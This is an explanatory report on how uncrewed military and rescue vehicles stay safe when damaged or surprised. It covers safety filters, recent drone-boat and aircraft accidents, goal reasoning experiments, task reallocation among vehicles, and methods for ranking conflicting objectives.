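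Hobbs and colleagues use the same mathematics to keep one aircraft from hitting another. They define the safe set so that some available command can always keep the aircraft inside it. A wingman that is at the minimum permitted distance but closing too fast is therefore outside the set, even though it has not yet broken the distance rule.

The condition depends on b, just as the stopping distance does. If braking is halved, the margin the filter calculates will still shrink by 7.5 metres a second at a margin of zero, even if the filter orders full braking. The condition also assumes that the vehicle starts with a positive margin. If someone turns the filter on while the vehicle is already in a forbidden state, the guarantee does not apply, and the commands that would restore the margin fastest may be dangerous.

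### Evidence from aircraft

The strongest operational evidence for this approach comes from the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force has used since 2014. The software repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When waiting any longer would make a recovery impossible, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 it pulled an aircraft out of a dive after the trainee flying it lost consciousness in a hard turn.

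An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without the system, so these rescues are good evidence that a late, automatic takeover can work. But the conditions were favourable, because the ground doesn't move, the Air Force had decades of data on how an F-16 responds to its controls, and pulling up is nearly always the right action. A count of rescues also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The designers had to ensure that the recovery itself didn't injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, a requirement that Hobbs and colleagues quote and adapt for their own analysis.

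That analysis concerns Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would keep the wingman from colliding with the lead or leaving the test range. A second monitor would watch quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and turn off the experimental software if any of them exceeded a limit. A safety pilot on board would be the final safeguard. The filter has to act well inside the monitor's and the pilot's limits, or they would end the test before it could intervene.

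Hobbs and colleagues used a method that looks for accidents in which no part breaks. For each command in the system, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe if someone gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it when needed, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Hobbs and colleagues listed five kinds of accident, six hazards and fourteen conditions that could lead to a hazard, including icing, loss of satellite navigation, a distracted pilot and a hostile takeover of the aircraft. They count entering prohibited airspace as an accident in itself, partly because another country might see it as aggression. By that standard, the Fire Scout flight was an accident even though nobody was hurt.

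The planned test relies heavily on people and good conditions. The aircraft would fly in daylight and clear weather, without an opponent, and the lead aircraft would fly planned manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues expect the pilots or the ground crew to notice anything unforeseen, and the pilots would then take control and end the test. An uncrewed wingman in combat would have no pilot on board to notice a problem or take over, so the analysis gives more support to using the design to test a neural network safely than to using it in war.

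### When the trusted layer fails

Several accidents in 2025 and 2026 began in the system's safety mechanisms, or with a stop that created a new danger.

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report that people could die if nobody corrected the software configuration.

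Anduril has described what appears to be the same event. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company attributed the towing to a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed, and argued that large trials are meant to expose such problems among systems built on different assumptions. That is a fair defence of the trial, but it does not make idling a good response for a whole group of boats. Whether or not the designers intended idling as a fallback, one shared fault stopped many boats at once, and each then needed a tow.

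A stationary boat also depends on other vessels to avoid it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as probably a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea GARC. The public accounts don't establish why the moving boat didn't avoid the stalled one.

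An accident a few weeks earlier involved a safety rule more directly. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone boat accelerated past and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He was not seriously injured. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

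Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. It sped off while still attached to the towboat, swerved from side to side, and turned back towards the towboat after the capsize, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain had no way to take control, and another captain put his own vessel between the drone boat and the man in the water.

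A rule to keep 80 metres away is sensible on the open sea, but a boat on a tow rope is presumably already breaking it when the software starts, and the direct way to comply was to move away fast. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the mistaken message was a command given in the wrong situation. In response, the engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and the July collision involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

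A YFQ-42A, one of the two collaborative combat aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. It was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. The crash involved a lower level of control. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The manufacturer changed the software, and the type was flying again by 21 May.

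In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said that this autopilot was a new one for hard manoeuvring and had flown only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties. The new autopilot also contained the protections that stop a command from overstressing the aircraft. An autopilot of this type uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce the desired motion. If the weight or balance in the model is wrong, the control movements are wrong too, much as a wrong braking figure makes the boat's monitor fail.

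A Simplex monitor above this autopilot might not have helped, because a backup sending commands through the same autopilot would have relied on the same miscalculation. The backup needs its own route to the controls, or the shared parts need a much longer record than 43 flights. Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations. The argument is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, as long as testing reveals the faults that would matter later. This fault appeared just after take-off, but one that depends on battle damage or a half-empty weapons bay might not appear in ordinary flights.

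### Stopping or carrying on

The drone boats that idled or stalled in 2025 show that stopping has drawbacks even in a friendly exercise at sea. Lazarus and colleagues offer a way to reason about these drawbacks in their parachute example. They penalise the software by 1 if the drone leaves its safe envelope and by a smaller amount, c, if it opens the parachute. If the drone could decide only once, opening the parachute would be worthwhile whenever the probability of leaving the envelope exceeded c.

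Suppose, for illustration, that stopping on a test range is one-thousandth as bad as an accident. An uncrewed vehicle should then stop when the risk of an accident reaches 1 in 1,000. If the same vehicle is carrying wounded people under shellfire, stopping might be half as bad as an accident, and the same rule would have it continue until the risk reached 1 in 2. The threshold rises 500-fold although the vehicle is the same. A designer who sets c in the factory, fixing the harm of stopping relative to that of an accident, is therefore assuming how dangerous it will be to stop in places the designer has never seen.

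Stopping has worse consequences in war. A stationary vehicle is easier to hit, and easier to capture along with its data and equipment. On a narrow road, it also holds up every vehicle behind it. And if jamming reliably makes a vehicle stop, an opponent can stop it with just a jammer.

There is still a good case for stopping, because it is easy to verify and people nearby can understand it. A damaged vehicle that keeps moving among civilians may hurt someone, and halting usually leaves time for help to arrive. The case is strongest when a vehicle can't tell what is around it, because it then can't reliably estimate the risk of carrying on.

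Degraded operation lies between stopping and carrying on as before. The vehicle continues the parts of its task that it can still do safely, but with less speed, range or precision. If the boat with halved braking slows from 15 to about 10.7 metres per second, its stopping distance returns to 120 metres and its old monitor distance is valid again. A 30-kilometre journey then takes about 47 minutes instead of 33. The delay could matter to survivors in cold water, but they would be worse off if the boat stopped.

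A vehicle can also degrade one function at a time. A boat whose raft detector may be unreliable could still relay radio messages, and an armed vehicle whose sensors may be unreliable could keep moving with its weapons locked. Some limits also depend on how long the vehicle breaches them. Hobbs and colleagues include soft constraints of this kind in their flight test. Crossing the lead aircraft's turbulent wake quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can cause wear or loss of control. A degraded vehicle could similarly breach a soft limit briefly to reach a safer place.

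*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists graceful degradation among the properties that software should bring to military equipment, and argues that methods proven in civilian use still need validation against real adversaries. Experiments have begun with movement control. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with two Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratories on FALCON, a learning system that adjusts a vehicle's control laws in real time. Aurora demonstrated the system on uncrewed boats under a DARPA programme and reports that safety improved in difficult conditions. A controller of this kind might learn that the search boat now turns and brakes differently, and compensate within seconds.

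Degraded operation makes a system more complex. If ten components can each be working or broken, there are 1,024 combinations. Engineers cannot design and verify a separate mode for each, so they have to group the combinations, and a grouping that suits one kind of damage may be wrong for another. The vehicle must also detect its own faults correctly. A boat that misclassifies a current as a fouled propeller will slow down unnecessarily, and the reverse error will leave it going too fast to stop.

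Adaptive control further complicates run-time assurance. Engineers can treat a learning controller as unproven and keep a fixed backup behind it, but after damage the backup's braking figure is wrong. Updating that figure fixes the problem but makes the trusted backup depend on a learned estimate. One cautious compromise is to let the estimate lower the braking that the backup assumes, and never raise it above the tested value. An estimate that is too low then makes the boat slower than necessary, while one that is too high does no worse than the original design. An opponent who can fool the sensors could still force the boat to move very slowly.

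## Revising plans, goals and the division of tasks

A vehicle slowed by damage or bad conditions may no longer be able to finish its mission as planned. Its software can then repair the plan, make a new plan for the same goal, or change the goal.

Suppose a battery-powered underwater vehicle has to map four blocks of seabed. It moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes an hour to reach the blocks. Each block has eight parallel 900-metre legs, which take ten minutes each. Including an hour for the trip home, the mission should take 440 minutes, and the battery lasts 480. Just as the vehicle starts mapping, an unexpected current of 0.5 metres per second begins to flow away from home. A leg towards home now takes 15 minutes, a leg away from home takes 7.5, and the trip home will take 90.

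Repairing a plan means changing only the parts that no longer work. The software could keep the route and correct the timings, but the mission would then take 510 minutes, half an hour longer than the battery lasts. Replanning means searching for another way to reach the same goal. If the vehicle ran all the legs after the second across the current, each would take about 10.6 minutes and the mission would take 491 minutes, still longer than the battery lasts. If the software finds no faster plan, it has to change the goal. It could leave out a quarter of the last block and bring the vehicle home after about 470 minutes.

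Only the mapping goals can change. Keeping enough charge to get home is a constraint, which *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a goal that must always hold.

The original instruction can also limit the new goal, as it does in *NavHarness* (2026). When the navigation agent meets an unexpected stairway, it sets itself the corrective goal of returning to the corridor, then resumes its route. The software does not mark the unfinished part of the route as complete. The survey vehicle needs similar records, because operators who believed it had mapped the whole last block might send ships across the part it skipped.

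### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

Goal reasoning methods let a system change its goals, not only its plan for reaching them. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) reviews work on these methods at the US Naval Research Laboratory, much of which uses a model called goal-driven autonomy. He considers goal reasoning useful when an operator isn't always available and nobody can specify in advance which goal suits every situation, since otherwise the software could just look up the right goal.

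The cycle starts with plan monitoring, which compares expectations with observations. The survey vehicle's first leg runs towards home, and after ten minutes the vehicle should have covered 900 metres. It has covered only 600, so monitoring detects a discrepancy.

The software then generates possible explanations for the shortfall. The cause could be a current of 0.5 metres per second or a fouled propeller that had cut the vehicle's speed by a third. The two explanations imply different times for the next leg, shown in minutes.

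| | Leg towards home | Leg away from home | Trip home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Current | 15 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Fouled propeller | 15 | 15 | 90 |

The vehicle completes its second leg in 7.5 minutes, which fits the current and rules out the propeller.

In the next step, goal formulation, the software proposes new goals in response to the explanation. It might propose mapping three and three-quarter blocks, or surfacing to report the current to the operators. Goal management then compares the new goals with those already pending and selects one for the planner. In a later version of the model, the software can respond to a discrepancy by continuing, repairing the plan, generating new plans for the same goal, deferring the goal, or dropping it.

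The simplest way to choose among pending goals is to give each a priority number and pursue the highest. But a vehicle that always pursues the most urgent goal may later find that it lacks the battery for the rest of its mission. Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, therefore have the software choose a whole sequence of tasks. It looks for the set of tasks T, and the order, that

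maximises Σ r(T), subject to Σ cᵢ(T) < Bᵢ for every i

where r is the reward for a task, cᵢ its cost of type i (such as time or risk), and Bᵢ the budget for that cost. The software can also choose to complete a quarter, half or three-quarters of a task, as in the survey example. How to set the rewards is a separate problem, which arises whenever objectives conflict.

### Experiments from 2010 to 2021

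Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced the cycle in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010) with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) describes as a training tool for Navy officers. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises the three scenarios. In one, a severe storm begins while a ship is carrying cargo, and the ship acquires the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. The other two involve a hidden submarine.

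Molineaux, Klenk and Aha reported that ARTUE performed well and that every component contributed. However, its designers had written the rules for deriving goals from explanations and had fixed the goals' priorities. The tests therefore showed that ARTUE could select a suitable goal from those its designers had anticipated, which is easier than responding to an event that no rule covers.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) tested the explanation step separately. Its agent keeps a record of what has happened, including events it could not observe. When an observation contradicts the record, the agent tries adding or removing an event, or changing an assumption about the starting conditions, until no contradiction remains. It prefers the explanation that needs the fewest changes.

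The researchers simulated 25 problems with Mars rovers, in which the agent could not directly see sand, pits or wind. The agent achieved 78.7 per cent of its goals, compared with 65.3 per cent for a version that replanned without explaining anything. In 25 satellite problems, the figures were 76.0 and 52.5 per cent. When they made the hazards on Mars three times as common, the explaining agent achieved goals 50 per cent more often than the other version. This is good evidence that explanation can help, although the agent's model already included all these kinds of hazard.

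The Tactical Battle Manager, described in 2017, applied a modified form of the cycle to air combat beyond visual range. It controlled uncrewed wingmen that would fly with a human pilot, and it changed goals when the pilot gave an order, when it expected its current goal to fail, or when a better opportunity appeared. Aha reports simulated fights between two teams of four aircraft, with 200 runs for each pairing. Against a scripted program that experts helped design, the Tactical Battle Manager won 165 runs and lost 5.

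An ablation study measured how much each part of the system contributed by replacing parts with simpler versions. The full system beat every reduced version, including the one with all the parts simplified, by 127 wins to 50 in that case. It also changed goals about five times as often as a version with only a basic discrepancy detector.

These scores are weaker evidence for the value of changing goals than they may seem. The simplified goal manager could still change goals, but it considered only the nearest opponent when choosing a target. The version with every part simplified also beat the scripted program, by 133 wins to 23, so much of the advantage over the script came from features that the full and simplified versions shared. All the opponents were programs, which may be easier to predict than human pilots trying to mislead the system. Fighter pilots did fly simulated missions with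 one to three of the wingmen, and reported that the software reduced their workload.

Goal-driven autonomy has also controlled a real vehicle. Aha describes tests with a small underwater vehicle that was surveying an area when a simulated surface vessel appeared. If the software detected only engine noise, it continued the survey. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, sent the vehicle to a safe point, and resumed the survey after the pings stopped. The software responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. The trials showed that the whole cycle can run on a small vehicle's computer, but the water was calm and the designers had written a rule for pings in advance.

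Wilson and Aha's 2021 study simulated a harder problem and had less encouraging results. Two underwater vehicles had four hours to survey three regions of Boston Harbor for mine-like objects while two surface vessels passed through. An underwater vehicle accumulated risk when it was within 150 metres of a surface vessel, at a rate that rose steadily to 100 points a second at zero distance. The risk budget was 1,000 points, which 20 seconds at 75 metres would use up.

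Wilson and Aha compared four methods of choosing goals with two baselines, one that never replanned and one that replanned but could not change its goals or their order. The vehicles reconsidered their goals every three minutes or whenever they detected a discrepancy. Over five randomised trials, all four methods earned less reward on average than the baseline that never replanned. Only one of the four kept average risk within the budget, and it earned the second-lowest reward of all the methods and baselines.

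A vehicle that moves away from ships has less time to survey, so some trade-off between reward and risk is reasonable. But three of the four methods gave up reward without keeping risk under control. Wilson and Aha suspect that the safest method earned little because conditions often invalidated its plans before the vehicles could finish them. If so, changing goals too readily can also reduce reward, though five trials are too few to settle this.

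### Later work and a challenge from planning research

Later researchers have studied how goal reasoning connects to vehicle control and whether it needs its own component. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) addresses the need to convert continuous measurements into symbols that a reasoning program can use, and back. In the survey example, someone has to decide how far behind schedule the vehicle must be before the software records "leg delayed". If the delay stays just below that threshold, goal reasoning may never begin.

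McKenney and Ruml argue that a good planner makes separate goal reasoning unnecessary. Their alternative, hindsight optimisation, assigns a penalty to each bad outcome, so the planner's only goal is to minimise the penalty. The software samples many possible states of the world that fit its observations. For each available action, it plans a few steps ahead in every sampled world and calculates the average penalty. It then takes the action with the lowest average, observes the result and starts again.

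McKenney and Ruml tested the method on a grid of 49 squares, where a Navy ship had to protect four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. In 200 random worlds, with three runs in each, the method had a lower average cost than fixed patrols or patrols that reacted to attacks. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The ship began to patrol even though nobody had given it that goal. McKenney and Ruml also criticise the evidence from removing ARTUE's goal reasoning. They point out that an engine stops if its carburettor is removed, but fuel injection or an electric motor might still be better.

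Their experiment did not include ARTUE, however, and the ship had unlimited time to plan each move. Someone also had to choose the penalties, such as 80 points for losing a cargo ship and 40 for losing the Navy ship. They criticise ARTUE's fixed priorities, but their own planner relies on fixed penalties. It can at least weigh those penalties against the likely results of each action.

Choosing between candidate goals remains a weak point. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) finds that none of the goal-driven autonomy studies it discusses explicitly examines what would happen under several alternative goals. The paper describes a way to choose a new goal based on how close it is to the original, whether it fits the actions already taken, and how much effort it would take to achieve. For the survey vehicle, mapping three and three-quarter blocks would do well by all three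 criteria.

### Reactions written in advance

Many robots have no component for changing goals and instead follow reactions their designers wrote in advance as behaviour trees. A tree for the survey vehicle might send it home if the battery has less than 70 minutes left, move it away if another vessel is too close, and otherwise have it follow the next leg.

The designers chose a battery reserve of 70 minutes because the trip home should take 60. Against the current it takes 90, so the vehicle runs out of power 1.2 kilometres from home even though it turns back when its tree specifies. The tree's low-battery branch still relies on the 60-minute estimate. A planner that recalculated the time needed to get home would avoid this failure.

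Rostamnia and colleagues list twelve limits of classical behaviour trees. The order of the branches is fixed, so a robot can't easily change its priorities when the cost of an action changes. Classical trees usually assume actions have predictable results and the robot knows all the relevant facts. They don't record what a behaviour is for, and they may show where a task failed but not why. After an interruption, a robot may have to start its task again, so a survey vehicle that moves away from a ship during its sixth leg might return to the first. Classical trees also offer little support for requirements such as using less energy.

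Forty-six researchers and practitioners answered the reviewers' questionnaire. Depending on the category of adaptation, only 4 to 15 per cent considered classical trees sufficient. Respondents valued the trees for coordinating reactions once other software had provided the necessary information.

Researchers have tried four main ways around these limits: generating a tree from a plan, a demonstration or a written instruction; adding new kinds of nodes; evolving a tree through repeated trials; and refining an existing tree. For example, nodes with memory let a robot resume an interrupted task at the right point. But each new kind of node can change how a tree works and make it harder to analyse. Evolving a tree may require a lot of computation, and the resulting tree may not be guaranteed to be safe.

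The 31 studies provided no explicit evidence on whether any of the four approaches can deal with impaired communications or an outdated mission, two gaps that are especially relevant to military use. This does not prove that they can't, as the reviewers point out about similar gaps in the evidence on classical trees. In industry, engineers often avoid the problem by shutting a robot down and restarting it after a significant change, partly because safety certification discourages changes during operation, but they can't do that with a vehicle under water.

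### Dividing tasks again after losing a vehicle

When a group loses a vehicle, the others have to share out its remaining tasks. A central computer can reassign them if every vehicle can reach it. Otherwise the vehicles can hold an auction among themselves, with each bidding for the tasks it could do well. One standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2009. It needs no auctioneer, because the vehicles alternate between bidding and agreeing on who won each task.

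During bidding, each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle. It bids for a task according to how much the task would add to its route:

bid = value of the route with the task − value of the route without it

Each vehicle adds the task for which its own bid is highest to its bundle, skipping any task for which it has a record of a higher bid from another vehicle, and repeats this until the bundle is full. In the agreement phase, the vehicles send their neighbours the highest bid they have recorded for each task and the name of the bidder. A vehicle that receives a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task. It also drops every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids for a route that included the lost task. It then bids again.

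If messages can reach every vehicle, directly or through other vehicles, the process ends with no task in two bundles. The total value is also at least half of the best possible if the vehicles work from the same facts and if taking on one task never makes another more valuable.

Suppose three boats are searching for survivors when boat 3 breaks down and reports that it cannot search areas C and D. Boats 1 and 2 each have time for one more area. Searching C is worth 10 points and searching D is worth 9, each minus a penalty for travelling there.

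| | Area C | Area D |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Boat 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 3 = 6 |

Both boats first bid for C. When they exchange bids, boat 2 learns that boat 1 has bid 8, so it gives up C and takes D. The total is 14 points, the best possible.

If a headland blocks the link between them, neither boat receives the other's bid. Both go to C, and no boat searches D. If the second search of C finds nothing new, the group gains 10 points and loses 5 for travel, a net score of 5. Each boat has followed the algorithm correctly and has no sign that anything is wrong.

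Wilson and Aha use a method that depends less on constant messages. Every vehicle plans for the whole team with the same software, so it knows what the others will do if they have the same data. In the example, both boats would calculate that boat 1 should take C and boat 2 should take D, without exchanging bids.

But a broken link can also leave the boats with different data. Suppose boat 2 discovers a wreck that raises its travel cost to D from 3 to 8. It calculates that boat 1 should now take D and boat 2 should take C, which is worth 12 points, compared with 9 if they keep the original division. Boat 1 does not know about the wreck and still goes to C, so both boats search C and neither searches D. Wilson and Aha designed their method for unreliable underwater communications, but their simulated vehicles could communicate continuously, so the experiment did not test this weakness.

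A broken link can also make a working boat appear lost. If boat 3 had simply gone silent, the others would have needed a time limit for treating it as lost. A short limit might lead them to search areas that boat 3 was still searching, while a long one would leave its areas unsearched for longer if it had broken down. Under jamming, each boat might treat all the others as lost and try to do every task itself.

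Before departure, the boats could agree which one searches each area if the link fails. Assigning D to boat 2 would restore the original example's 14-point division without any messages, but D would go unsearched if boat 2 had also broken down. When the link returns, the boats can compare their records and correct the duplication, but they cannot recover the lost time, which may matter more to survivors in cold water than the points reflect.

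Auctions can also work alongside behaviour trees. Rostamnia and colleagues describe a design in which separate parts of each robot's tree identify tasks, bid for them and carry them out. The auction layer reassigns a robot's tasks if the robot fails completely, and can adjust the robot's costs if it fails partially. The adjustment depends on diagnosing the fault correctly. A boat that hasn't detected its own fouled propeller will underestimate its travel costs, and may keep winning tasks that another boat could finish sooner.

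### When the explanation is wrong

The most serious weakness of goal-driven autonomy is that a wrong explanation can lead the vehicle to pursue the wrong goal efficiently. Suppose the survey vehicle's software concludes after the first leg, without waiting for the second, that the propeller is fouled, and sets a new goal of going home for repairs. The planner predicts that the trip will take 90 minutes, and it does, because home lies against the current. The plan monitor therefore finds no discrepancy. The vehicle gets home safely, but its propeller was never fouled, and it has mapped only one-eighth of the first of its four blocks.

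Only an action for which the right and wrong explanations predict different results, such as a leg away from home, could have revealed the mistake. Checking the plan against observations did not help, because both explanations make the same prediction for the planned journey. Better planning would not have helped either, because the plan was right for the goal.

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that an agent using DiscoverHistory may choose a wrong explanation, but it can withdraw one that later observations contradict. It considers only one possible world at a time, so it does not look for an action that would distinguish between two explanations. It also favors explanations with the fewest changes. If a vehicle has a fouled propeller and is also in a current, the agent may wrongly choose a single cause that roughly fits the observations.

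Errors can also reinforce each other when one component relies on another. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes software for a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers. The software infers the soldiers' actions from what it observes and hears, infers their plan from those actions, and chooses a goal that supports the plan. To save time, it also uses the predicted plan to help infer the soldiers' next actions, assuming the prediction is correct. If it mistakes a withdrawal for a move to a new observation post, it may interpret later movements as part of that move too. The plan recogniser tolerates missing or mislabelled actions, which reduces the risk from a single error but not from a consistent misreading.

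Designers can make the software keep several explanations and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. For the survey vehicle, running one more leg is a quick test. If the cause is a current, the leg takes 7.5 minutes and produces useful data. If the propeller is fouled, the vehicle spends 15 minutes travelling away from home and needs another 15 to get back, which could matter if the propeller is getting worse. Hindsight optimisation accounts for both possibilities but undervalues the test. It plans for each sampled world as if the true cause were already known, so it assigns no value to the information an action provides.

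Human operators can sometimes work out why a vehicle is not behaving as expected. In May 2005, NASA's operators noticed that the Opportunity rover was moving less than expected across a Martian dune. They could not fully observe its surroundings, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and made a new plan to free it. The rover could wait while they did this, but an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

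An opponent can also plant evidence that leads a system to the wrong explanation. The vehicle tested in Chesapeake Bay treated sonar pings as a sign of a hostile vessel and retreated until they stopped. Anyone who knew this rule could prevent the survey with just a sound source that emitted pings. The designers could limit how long the vehicle postpones its survey, but it would then sometimes return while a real threat was still nearby.

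## Ranking objectives that conflict

A system that can revise its plans and goals still needs a rule for choosing when no option is best in every respect. Engineers have three main ways to encode the importance of competing objectives. They can assign each objective a weight, put the objectives in priority order, or turn all but one into constraints and optimize the remaining one.

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle has to carry wounded people out of a town, and its planner finds three routes.

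| Route | Time (minutes) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.40 |
| B | 28 | 0.15 |
| C | 45 | 0.05 |

No route beats another on both time and concealment, so the choice depends on how much each matters.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each cost by a number for its importance and adds the results. If option x has costs c₁(x) to cₙ(x), the software picks the x that

minimises Σ wᵢcᵢ(x)

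Minutes and probabilities have different units, so the designer first has to put them on comparable scales. Dividing each time by 45 minutes, the time for the slowest route, gives

cost = w × detection + (1 − w) × time/45

| Route | Cost at w = 0.2 | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.422 | 0.404 |
| B | 0.528 | 0.386 | 0.197 |
| C | 0.810 | 0.525 | 0.145 |

The vehicle takes A at a weight w of 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.9. It switches from A to B at a weight of about 0.42, and from B to C at about 0.79.

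This method assumes that a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, at a fixed rate of exchange. At w = 0.5, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point makes up for 27 seconds of delay. Changing from A to B is justified at that rate because it adds only 19 seconds per point, but changing from B to C adds 102 seconds per point and is not.

Critics object that weights hide moral choices. Even a weight of 0.5, which looks even-handed, sets an exchange rate between points and a wounded person's time. That rate would be 36 seconds per point if the designer had divided by 60 minutes. Defenders can reply that anyone can calculate the exchange rate and the switching points, as above, and show them to a commander or a doctor. This is a good reply if somebody does the calculation before the mission.

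The scaling can also make the vehicle switch to a riskier route when conditions change. Suppose the software always divides by the time for the slowest available route, and a landslide closes C. The slowest route is now B, at 28 minutes. At w = 0.5, A then scores 0.557 and B scores 0.575. The vehicle picks the lower score, so it switches from B to A. The closure of a route it was not going to use has raised its chance of detection from 0.15 to 0.40. Dividing by a fixed time would prevent this.

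Adding up costs is also questionable when the value of one objective depends on another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives an additive formula by assuming that a person's preferences about one matter do not depend on the other. That assumption probably fails in an evacuation, because saving five minutes helps the wounded only if the vehicle gets through.

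Some reasonable compromises never rank first, whatever the weight. A fourth route that took 35 minutes with a 0.12 chance of detection would be faster than C and less likely to be detected than B, but at every value of w one of the original routes would score better.

### Priority orders

In a priority order, a lower objective counts only between options that are equal on every higher one. With the costs listed from most to least important, x beats y if, for some k,

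c₁(x) = c₁(y), …, cₖ₋₁(x) = cₖ₋₁(y), and cₖ(x) < cₖ(y)

The vehicle takes route C if detection ranks first and route A if time ranks first. It never takes route B, because B is not the best on either objective.

With a ranking, the designer doesn't have to specify how much of one objective to trade for another. This helps because people can often say that safety comes before speed without being able to say how many seconds of delay a gain in safety is worth. A ranking can also reduce computation. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025) describe a planner for teams of robots that searches directly for the best plan under a given ranking, whereas earlier methods first computed a set of compromises. They tested it with up to ten objectives and 35 robots.

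In return, the designer has to accept that no gain on a lower objective, however large, can make up for any loss on a higher one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what a person must believe for this to be rational. They begin with the four axioms of expected utility theory, which concern preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
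- Transitivity: a person who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A person who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, that number may become a list of numbers, which the person compares in priority order.

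Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom they call Safety First. It holds that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Suppose that outcome is the capture of the vehicle with its passengers. Continuity would require some tiny risk of capture at which a fast trip is exactly as good as a slow trip with no risk. Under Safety First there is no such risk, because the fast trip is worse at any risk above zero and better at zero. Write [α, p] for a gamble that avoids capture with probability α and otherwise has the prospects p. The person then ranks gambles by the rule

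[α, p] is at least as good as [β, q] if α > β, or if α = β and p is at least as good as q

A strict order therefore makes sense only if no benefit could justify the slightest extra risk of the worst outcome. Detection is not such an outcome, because some benefits do justify a slightly higher risk of it. If the vehicle could wait under cover with a 0.02 chance of detection, an order that puts avoiding detection first would keep it there while its passengers went without surgery. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict orders suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that these may be less common in practice.

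Benavoli and colleagues propose an instruction to shut down as a better candidate for strict priority. They rank obeying it above every task because a valuable enough task could outweigh obedience if it were only one weighted term among others. Strict priority is also practical here because each option either obeys the instruction or doesn't, so many options tie and the lower objectives can decide between them.

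The main objection to strict orders is that, because measured quantities rarely tie, a trivial gain on one objective outweighs a large loss on a lower-ranked one. Given two routes with detection chances of 0.050 and 0.051, the vehicle would choose the first even if it took an hour longer and no one could estimate the chances that precisely. The usual remedy is slack, which treats all options within a set distance of the best as equal. With a slack of 0.10 on detection, B and C both qualify, and the vehicle takes B because it is faster.

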